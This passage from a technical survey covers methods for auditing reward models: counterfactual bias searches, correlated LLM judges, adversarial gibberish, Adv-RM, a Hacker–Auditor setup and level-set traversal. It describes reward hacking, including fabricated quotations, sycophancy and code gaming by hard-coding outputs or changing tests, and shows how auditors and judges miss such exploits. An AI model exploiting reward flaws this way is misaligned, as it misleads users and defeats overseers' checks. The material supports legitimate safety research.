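where $y^{+A}$ has the attribute and $y^{-A}$ lacks it. The value of $j$ is 1 if a judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other version, and 0.5 for a tie. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. An attribute counts as a bias when $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, so it raises the score on average but usually loses with the judge.

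A bias in this sense doesn't always produce false approvals, because a response with an unwanted trait may still be acceptable overall.

To make the pairs, a language model rewrites a sampled answer so that it has the attribute, with instructions to change nothing else, but in practice rewriters do change other things. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points more to text without typos and doesn't react to cheerfulness. A rewriter that makes an answer more cheerful may also correct its typos. The rewrite would then score 0.5 points higher than the original, and the increase would look like an effect of cheerfulness.

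Reber and colleagues fix this by rewriting twice. If $w_+$ adds the attribute and $w_-$ removes it, they compute

$$r(x, w_+(y)) - r(x, w_-(w_+(y)))$$

The rewriter has now removed the typos from both versions, so the difference is correctly zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the score is additive. It fails if, for example, adding jargon also lengthens a text while removing jargon shortens it.

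Wang and colleagues instead compare a single rewrite with the original, and as a safeguard they use three rewriters in the final tests, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models can react to a language model's writing style. Agreement between the three rewriters protects against the effects of any one rewriter's style, but not against habits they all share.

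### Selection and held-out tests

The search begins with up to 64 candidate attributes per topic. In each round, the program measures $R$ and $J$ on a new batch of prompts and keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures. A language model then proposes four variations of each remaining candidate, and the next round tests those too.

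After five rounds, Wang and colleagues tested the surviving attributes on held-out prompts with all three rewriters. They corrected for the number of attributes tested, then removed duplicates and attributes they thought people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They then tested these on a final set of unseen prompts. To pass, a candidate had to raise the score for at least two of the three rewriters, and the judge had to disfavor it for at least two. Ten passed. Of the other seven, three raised the score but the judge didn't reliably disfavor them, two were disfavored but didn't reliably raise the score, and two met neither condition.

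The table gives results for six of the 17, with one figure per rewriter. The first four passed.

| Attribute | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Claim to learn continuously from conversations | The model's consciousness | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
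| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Long bullets in place of short ones | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

The last row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. With only the first rewriter, long bullets would have looked like the largest flaw in the study. The measured effect was less than a sixth as large with the other two.

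### Triple spaces and invented quotations

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, but one contained a typo, which led the program to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. This attribute lowered the score by 0.40, and the next variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The search kept both, presumably because the judge almost never preferred them. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91, and the one after that was triple spaces. Variations can therefore reach flaws that the samples don't contain, provided that the search keeps some candidates that haven't yet raised the score.

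The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested them on all 20 topics, the spaces clearly raised the score on 11 and clearly lowered it on seven. The average change ranged from +2.37 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for workplace emails. A developer who checked only emails and Python questions would conclude that the reward model penalizes extra spaces. An accurate name for this flaw must include the kinds of prompt where it occurs.

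In one example of the invented quotations, a user asks whether an update to the game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC users play together. The original answer says the claim can't be verified. The rewritten answer adds a made-up quotation from the game's developer, FromSoftware: "No crossplay changes." Wang and colleagues suspected that such quotations were one case of a more general flaw, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, which called for specific, subtly false details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6 percent of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 2.52 means a 93 percent chance that a rater would choose the fabricated version.

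Some of the other names may be too narrow as well. Wang and colleagues published three randomly chosen pairs for each of three attributes: the quotations, the mental health suggestion, and descriptions of mistakes that get people caught. In eight of the nine pairs, the original answer was a refusal or a statement that the model couldn't verify something. Perhaps adding almost any sentence to a bare refusal raises its score. Adding a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this.

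### How much did the search miss?

To test whether the rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search that each tested 320 attributes per topic. One tested them all at once, one used three rounds, and one used five. Five rounds found the strongest and most varied biases, followed by three. But this is weak evidence, because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

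They also planted biases to test whether the program's first step, which proposes traits from samples and scores, would identify the right trait. They chose three traits that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. Whenever the trait appeared, they added a fixed bonus to the reward, along with random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a score.

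It could do so even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. This suggests that the language model proposes familiar traits without much help from the scores, which makes the result less reassuring. Success depended more on how common the trait was than on the noise, and was highest when many samples had the trait and many didn't. With only ten trials per setting, the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment also tested only common, familiar traits, so it can't show how often the full search would find something as odd as triple spaces.

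### Two other ways to search

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) looks for flaws in language models that judge which of two answers is better. A larger model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display a known bias, starting from a list of seven. When the judge picks the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads the expanded explanation and names any new bias it finds.

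A judge's explanation may not reflect the real cause of its choice, so each candidate bias must also pass a test on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher rewrites every incorrect answer to display the bias, and the program keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises. Across seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the method found 14 to 48 biases per judge and raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

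A bias counts if it raises the error rate at all, so the number of biases is less impressive than it looks. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" counted because it raised the rate from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The same judge's list of 14 includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias". Wang and colleagues' significance tests would probably have removed many of these biases.

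*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a small language model, the explainer, to propose the traits. The explainer reads two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and names behaviors that might explain the difference. A rewriter then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The behavior passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer is then trained on the behaviors that pass as examples of good explanations and on those that fail as examples of bad ones.

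After this training, 38 to 48 percent of the proposed behaviors passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o with no special training, the figure was 35 to 38 percent. The tests ignore the size of the change, so about a quarter of proposals would pass if edits moved the score up or down at random.

To find biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs. They kept a behavior only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model had contradicted a human label. After grouping, six remained:

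- padding
- formal, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details back
- drifting into related topics
- forceful wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Using human labels has the advantage of not needing a judge model. But each label applies to a whole response, so a person may have preferred the other response because it was correct, without minding the padding. The prompt for proposing behaviors also lists unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as examples of shortcuts, so He and colleagues had partly suggested three of the six in advance.

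### Who decides that an approval is false?

In Wang and colleagues' method, an attribute is a flaw only if a language model says so, and that model may share the reward model's blind spots. Let $H(A)$ be the share of people who prefer the version with the attribute. Among attributes that raise the score, the audit can go wrong in two ways:

$$\text{false alarm: } J(A) < 0.5 \le H(A), \qquad \text{missed flaw: } H(A) < 0.5 \le J(A)$$

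A person who reads the final list can catch a false alarm. A missed flaw never gets onto the list.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found such blind spots. It used counterfactual pairs for five traits, collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per trait, and compared these with the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Vague answers are an even clearer problem for an audit, because both the reward models and the judges favored them much more than people did. An auditor using one of those judges would probably have found that vagueness raises the score and then dismissed it as harmless.

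Human spot checks take little work. Judging 100 pairs for one attribute gives $H(A)$ with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. People can also catch errors in the automated steps. When Lai and colleagues built a harder version of JudgeBench, they started with 1,341 pairs that a strong judge had apparently gotten wrong. Human reviewers found that in 163 of them (12 percent), the two answers reached the same result, so these were not real errors by the judge.

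People who check only the final list won't find the flaws the judge missed. The search discards the attributes the judge accepts in every round, so a developer would also need to show people the ones that raised the score most. Even then, when a user asks for support for a conspiracy theory, readers will disagree about whether a suggestion to see a mental health professional is patronizing or kind. The judge usually preferred the answer without it, and the researchers agreed, but another group of raters might not. Human raters can also miss subtle fabrications, which may be how a reward model comes to favor them.

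*Judges from several developers.* A panel of judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known preferences. The three judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is roughly

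$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items.

It is less clear how much using a judge from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. But among the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Even a different type of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models. Some of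 these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since every accurate judge would disagree with an incorrect label and be marked wrong.

Adding weaker judges to a panel makes its errors more independent but doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones and got the equivalent of 3.83 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In an audit, the weaker judges might be more useful for choosing which attributes to show people than for voting. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking any panel against a small set of trusted examples.

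*Answer keys.* Questions with known answers can reveal a flaw without a judge's opinion. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one Wang and colleagues audited, on such questions. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. That is a flaw, at least on questions the reward model can otherwise answer. But an answer key can't settle whether a response is too flattering or too vague.

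Planting a known flaw lets a developer measure how often a search finds it. Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the judge, because they replaced Claude with a version of the same reward model that subtracted the bonus instead of adding it, which guaranteed that the "judge" would penalize the flaw. A developer could train a flaw into the reward model and keep the real judge. This would test the whole procedure, but only on flaws that someone had thought to plant.

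## What does adversarial optimization find that sampling misses?

Sampling favors text that the base model is likely to write, while adversarial optimization gives little or no weight to how likely the text is. In the earlier four-answer example, a maximizer would return only garbage and miss the fabricated quotations, while sampling above a threshold of 3 finds the fabricated quotations and almost always misses the garbage.

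A scorer can pass millions of random tests and still make mistakes that an optimizer could find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too short or too long, so it cut through one sphere or the other and left some points on the wrong side. By the $3/n$ rule, 10 million samples without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 3 in 10 million, so the test does not rule out such points. An optimizer can follow the network's derivatives toward them.

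### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that maximized the score of Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for triple spaces. The search did not require the text to be plausible. For comparison, Zhang, Huo and colleagues also scored GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts and strings of 2,048 random tokens.

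| Response | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Optimized gibberish | +43.78 | 100% |

All 800 optimized responses, eight per prompt, scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The average gap was 26.3 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a rater would prefer the gibberish. The triple spaces raised the score by about one point.

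Only particular strings of gibberish score this highly, and it takes a search to find them. Random tokens scored badly, and the gibberish that the search started from averaged −18.15. A related reward model built on the language model Qwen had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its average score was −7.94 for random tokens, +8.12 for GPT-5's answers and +14.81 for optimized gibberish, and 743 of 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's.

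Sampling would almost certainly miss these strings. With $\beta = 1$, a gain of 26.3 points multiplies a response's weight by 260 billion. For gibberish to make up half of the tilted distribution, the base model would have to write it about once in 260 billion responses. A chat model probably writes such strings far less often.

Scoring unfinished responses might not help either. Zhang and colleagues cut another set of gibberish responses, which averaged +33.64, to different lengths. At lengths up to 1,792 tokens, the shortened versions scored below GPT-5's average. The last 256 tokens raised the average from about 7 to more than 30. A sampler that ranked beginnings by their current score would probably have discarded these.

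The result proves that the approved set contains extreme false approvals, but it does little to explain them. The published examples consist of repeated fragments, bits of computer code and words from several languages. A developer can't easily identify a trait in them and test it on ordinary answers, the way Wang and colleagues did with triple spaces.

### High on one reward model, low on another

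Training a chat model to maximize the score often produces good answers instead of gibberish. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the optimal number of steps, and many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Their method, Adv-RM, adds a second reward model to steer the search toward bad responses.

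The method begins by rescaling both reward models so that their scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ for each prompt is the average score that the target reward model gives to the starting model's responses. Reinforcement learning then trains an adversarial policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

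where $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's. The constant $C$ is large enough that missing the threshold always earns less than passing it.

Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so the second model's score counts for far more than the target's. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 2 on the target and 1 on the second model earns $2 - 10 = -8$. One that scores 0.5 and −2 earns $0.5 + 20 = 20.5$. One that scores −0.1 and −5 gets the penalty because its target score is below the threshold. Adv-RM therefore searches for the approved responses that the second model rates worst, rather than for the target's maximum.

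Rewarding any large disagreement between the two models might have led the policy to responses that both score highly, one far more highly than the other. Subtracting $\lambda r_2$ makes it more likely that the responses it finds are bad.

A filter then keeps any response the policy wrote during training that the target scores above $T(x)$ and whose difference $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one ordinary response in 40 would meet the second condition.

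Disagreement between reward models is a good sign of a false approval only among adversarial responses. Bukharin and colleagues measured this in a synthetic setup, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and two small ones learned from its labels. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among adversarial ones. A developer who samples ordinary text therefore can't substitute a second reward model for a judge.

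In the same setup, Adv-RM generated four responses per prompt and submitted the one with the most disagreement. An attack passed the strict test if the target scored it above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 93 percent of Adv-RM's attacks passed, compared with 3 percent for maximizing the target's score alone. The pass rate fell to 73 percent without the filter and to 16 percent with equal weights on the two reward models. It was zero without the threshold, presumably because the policy could then get a high reward for text that both models score badly.

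Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the adversarial response above another response that a judge considered better. Four people judged 50 samples per method, and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also served as judges.

| Target | Maximizing score alone, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
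|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People confirmed 83 percent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron-70B, but Llama 405B, as the judge, confirmed only 24 percent. An automated audit with that judge would have dismissed most of the flaws. Both models come from the Llama family, so they may share some blind spots.

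Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the other models worked weakly on Skywork-Gemma-27B, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models.

A chat model seldom leaves out all its punctuation, so plain sampling would probably miss that flaw. But unlike the gibberish from Zhang and colleagues' search, the flaw is easy to describe from a few examples. An examiner could then measure its effect by removing the punctuation from ordinary answers.

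Training the adversarial policy took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. The responses it found were not very diverse, which fits a search that rewards the most extreme disagreement but not variety.

### A hacker and an auditor

A second reward model can't expose a flaw that it shares with the first. Adv-RM, for example, would have trouble finding the preference for vague answers, which Bharadwaj and colleagues saw in all the reward models they tested.

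Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector that reads the first one's internal activations. They train two networks while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring responses. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's activations just before its final layer and estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

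$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim H}\big[r(x,y) + \lambda_A \ln A(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(H \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The middle term penalizes responses that the Auditor flags as exploits. With $\lambda_A = 1$, a trick that adds 3 points to the score but lowers $A$ from 90 percent to 1 percent isn't worth using, since the penalty grows by $\ln 90$, or about 4.5.

The KL term makes this search much closer to sampling than Adv-RM is. If the Auditor stopped changing and the Hacker's training converged, the derivation for KL-penalized policies would give

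$$H^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; A(x,y)^{\lambda_A/\beta}$$

This is the tilted distribution with less weight on the exploits the Auditor recognizes. Each time the Auditor learns to detect another exploit, others make up more of the distribution. This is similar to repairing a flaw and sampling again, except that the reward model doesn't change. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train the Hacker with PPO, which may find only some of what this distribution contains.

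The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are responses that raters preferred in the original data, checked against a separate measure for each task. The exploits have to come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with

$$S = (1 - C)\,G, \qquad G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_c)}{|r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)|}\right)$$

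where $y_h$ is the Hacker's response, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the responses that a rater chose and rejected for the same prompt. $G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one. $C$ is a cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the chosen one, and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is close to 1 if the Hacker improved on the rejected response in the same way that the chosen response did.

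If the rejected, chosen and Hacker responses score 1, 3 and 7, then $G = 2$. With $C = 0.9$, $S$ is 0.2, so the Hacker response may just be very good. With $C = 0.1$, $S$ is 1.8, and the Hacker response becomes a likely training example of an exploit.

The two networks also have to improve at a similar pace. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker's recent responses are evading detection. Its training also reuses stored exploits that it still misses, so that the Hacker can't return to exploits the Auditor no longer detects.

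Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, needlessly long answers and code gaming, which means passing tests by hard-coding outputs or changing the tests. They compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the genuine responses an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, while the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations evidently contain information about quality that its score doesn't reflect.

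That comparison may overstate the Auditor's performance, because the genuine responses came from the collection that supplied its training examples. In a broader test, the Auditor ranked a genuine response above an exploit about 82 percent of the time. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked fairly well on long answers, and vice versa, but neither was much better than chance on code gaming.

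The Hacker's tricks carried over more widely. Training it only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, even though sycophancy wasn't rewarded. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. A search in one area can therefore reveal a tendency in another, if someone measures it. But all three hacks were already well known, so the experiments don't show that the Hacker can find a new one. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which rules out closed models.

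### Moving along a level set

An optimizer can also change an input greatly while holding its score steady. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan et al., 2023) introduced Level Set Traversal, which starts from an image of one class and moves toward an image of another while keeping the classifier's confidence in the original class high.

Along any path inside a level set, the classifier's confidence doesn't change, so its derivative along the path is zero. For a path $\gamma(t)$ and confidence $f$, this means

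$$\nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t) = 0$$

The gradient is the direction in which the confidence changes fastest, and a small step perpendicular to it leaves the confidence almost unchanged. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so at any point there are 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient.

Let $x$ be the current image, $x_t$ the target image and $g$ the gradient of the classifier's loss for the original class. The algorithm takes the difference $\Delta x = x_t - x$, removes the part that lies along $g$, and moves a fraction $\eta$ of what remains:

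$$\Delta x_\perp = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{\Delta x \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

If the target is 3 units to the right and 4 units up, and the loss rises straight upward, the algorithm steps only to the right. Because level sets curve, each step can lose a little confidence, so the algorithm adds a small correction against $g$ to recover it. It stops if the confidence falls too far below the starting value.

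In one example, the algorithm altered a photograph of a goose to resemble a photograph of a Scottish terrier. The final image looked like the terrier to a person, but ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, still labeled it a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this with about 1,000 starting images from ImageNet and five targets for each. The final images were almost identical to their targets, with an average pixel difference of about 0.008.

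They also tested blends of each starting image and its final image, taken along the straight line between the two. Confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along these lines, compared with 0.99 for the starting images. So the approved set for "goose" at a high threshold contains the goose, a near-copy of the terrier and nearly every blend of the two. The same was true for other targets, so the set is shaped like a star, with the goose at the center and an arm reaching toward images of every other class tested.

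The classifier was less confident between the arms than along them. Balasubramanian and colleagues formed triangles from a starting image and two of its final images, and measured the classifier's confidence at 66 points in each. It averaged 0.56, compared with 0.96 along the lines from the starting image. Confidence also dropped quickly just past the end of an arm.

An approved set can extend so far because networks like ResNet-50 are approximately linear within small regions of the image space. If a classifier's output were a linear function of the pixels everywhere, each level set would be a flat surface extending forever. When there are many regions, a straight path that crosses $n$ of them can typically still avoid changing the output by staying perpendicular to all $n$ gradients, which leaves about $150{,}528 - n$ dimensions to move in.

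Level Set Traversal found false approvals that connect directly to correct ones, while those found by ordinary adversarial attacks appear isolated. An ordinary attack might alter a terrier photograph slightly until the classifier labels it a goose. Across 1,000 pairs, each made up of an altered image and a real image of the class the attack aimed at, confidence in that class was high for both images but fell to nearly zero on the line between them.

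A sampler would probably miss both kinds. An image generator that can draw a terrier is unlikely to reproduce the faint pixel pattern that makes ResNet-50 label it a goose. A random walk among pixels could follow an arm in principle, but most of its steps would go sideways into the gaps. The terrier images also don't show how much of the approved set is false under a realistic base distribution, because a set can have many long arms that together contain almost no probability.

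### Does the maximum or a typical sample show what a model has learned?

Researchers disagree about what such extreme inputs reveal about a model. This matters for AI safety because some early writers worried that a machine that learned human values from examples would leave out something essential. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts the researcher Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic human faces, including details such as nostrils that a programmer writing out rules for a face might forget. Perhaps, then, machines can learn other complicated concepts just as fully.

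Critics reply that a typical sample is the wrong thing to look at, because an AI system that makes plans will search for the plan that scores best. For them, the relevant image is the one that a face classifier scores highest, which they expect to look nothing like a face. The essay argues more generally that a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs isn't safe for directing "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

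Defenders of the analogy answer that people don't use image generators this way. A diffusion model samples images that fit a description, and the distribution it learned in training keeps them realistic. A planning system could similarly sample plausible plans that are likely to turn out well. Giving the scorer more influence would produce plans that score higher but look less realistic, and a designer can choose how much influence to give it, just as one picks $\beta$ in a tilted distribution.

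Critics reply that staying realistic can rule out the best solution to a hard problem, which may look unlike anything in the data. They say it works for faces because faces are common in the data. Some predict that a generator trained on images without faces would produce something nightmarish if a classifier steered it toward faces. Booth and colleagues used a similar effect when they left bags out of a generator's training data.

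Much of the disagreement comes from comparing two different functions. A generator learns which images are common, while a classifier learns a boundary between the classes in its training data, and its scores far from that data could be almost anything. Good samples from the generator are therefore no evidence that the image the classifier scores highest is a face. If that image doesn't look like a face, the classifier may still be reliable on ordinary photographs. The critics' analogy fits reward hacking better to the extent that training pushes the policy far from the base distribution.

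One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that sampling becomes equivalent to optimization, at least in theory, when the samples have to meet a very unlikely condition. In a 20-minute video game, for example, pressing buttons at random might have less than one chance in $10^{100}$ of beating even the first minor boss. But if you could sample from those random runs conditional on a high score, you would get expert play.

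The KL divergence puts a number on this. Restricting $p_0$ to an approved set $A$ multiplies the probability of every input in the set by $1/p_0(A)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\ge t} \,\|\, p_0) = \ln \frac{1}{p_0(A)}$$

A threshold that only one response in $10^{100}$ passes moves the distribution by 230 nats. If the threshold is the highest possible score, only the highest-scoring responses pass, so sampling from the approved set returns the same responses that an optimizer is meant to find.

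Another commenter objected that this assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. A model trained on a million random runs of the game would never have seen a successful one. Its predictions about success would barely affect its training loss, so they could be badly wrong. If asked for a successful run, it might produce nonsense. The first commenter agreed that the equivalence fails in practice for this reason.

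That objection is weaker in an audit, because the base distribution is the language model itself, including whatever odd probabilities it assigns to strange text. The sampling problem is then well defined, though it may be impossible to solve in practice. But when a condition is so unlikely that only strange text meets it, the samples no longer show which *plausible* responses a reward model wrongly approves, which was the reason for sampling.

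Better training may also bring a classifier's extremes closer to its typical inputs. The essay describes experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo with classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. Images optimized to change these classifiers' labels also changed the labels given by people who saw them for less than a second. The changes were up to 30 in size, while two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. The essay's author takes this as a clue that better training could remove most adversarial examples, while one commenter thinks such training treats only the symptoms.

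Results from Level Set Traversal give some support to the commenter. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they again reached close copies of unrelated images at high confidence, sometimes with faint traces of the original. The gaps between the arms had also filled in. Confidence stayed within 0.1 of the starting image's across 79 percent of each triangle, up from 51 percent in the ordinary network. In DeiT-S, a different type of image classifier, adversarial training lowered that share from 67 to 43 percent, so the effect depends on the network. An auditor who maximized the score of a robustly trained face classifier might get a recognizable face and still miss a large region of false approvals that a search along the level set would find.

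## What do feature visualization and model inversion add?

Feature visualization and model inversion use searches much like adversarial ones, but to study a network's inner workings. Feature visualization shows what one part of the network responds to, and model inversion shows how much of an input the network's outputs or activations retain. Both methods were developed mostly on image classifiers. They are useful for a reward model because they can target something more specific than the score, such as a single unit or a whole set of internal activations.

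### Why the raw pictures look like noise

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of a chosen unit on the input $x$. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a(x) - R(x)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is a regularizer, a penalty for inputs that look unnatural. The search usually starts from random pixels and takes small steps along the derivatives of both terms.

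Without the penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the early image classifier CaffeNet labels this noise a bell pepper, though no person would. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the activation without forming a picture. *Feature Visualization* (2017) attributes part of the noise to the design of the networks. Many layers skip pixels or merge neighboring ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the derivatives, and the search copies these patterns into the image.

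Common regularizers penalize differences between neighboring pixels, blur the image at every step, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They make the images easier to recognize, but an image generated for "bell pepper" may still show pieces of pepper scattered across the frame.

Even a clear image can lead an auditor to misidentify what a feature detects. In *Feature Visualization*, the image generated for one unit had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the search produced several images at once, with a bonus for differing from one another, some had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and also to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and color. An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring response could misidentify a reward model's flaw in the same way.

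### A prior brings the search close to sampling

The most realistic pictures come from regularizers that are themselves models of real data. Suppose the target is a reward $r(x)$ and the penalty is $R(x) = -\beta \ln p_0(x)$, so that inputs cost more the less likely they are under the base distribution. Then

$$\arg\max_x \big[r(x) + \beta \ln p_0(x)\big] = \arg\max_x \; p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

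The right side is the peak of the tilted distribution, so feature visualization with this penalty looks for the single most probable input. A sampler instead draws inputs in proportion to their probability.

The peak of a tilted distribution can be very different from its typical samples. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

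Adding random noise to each step closes most of this gap. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) treats the search as a random walk with the update

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \ln p(c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \ln p_0(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

where $c$ is the class whose probability the search raises. The first derivative pulls the image toward the class, the second keeps it realistic, and the noise stops it from settling on one picture. With small steps and $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = \epsilon_3^2/2$, the walk approximately samples from $p_0(x)\,p(c \mid x)$. Without the noise, it climbs to a peak and stays there. Replacing $\ln p(c \mid x)$ with $r(x)/\beta$ would make it a sampler for the tilted distribution.

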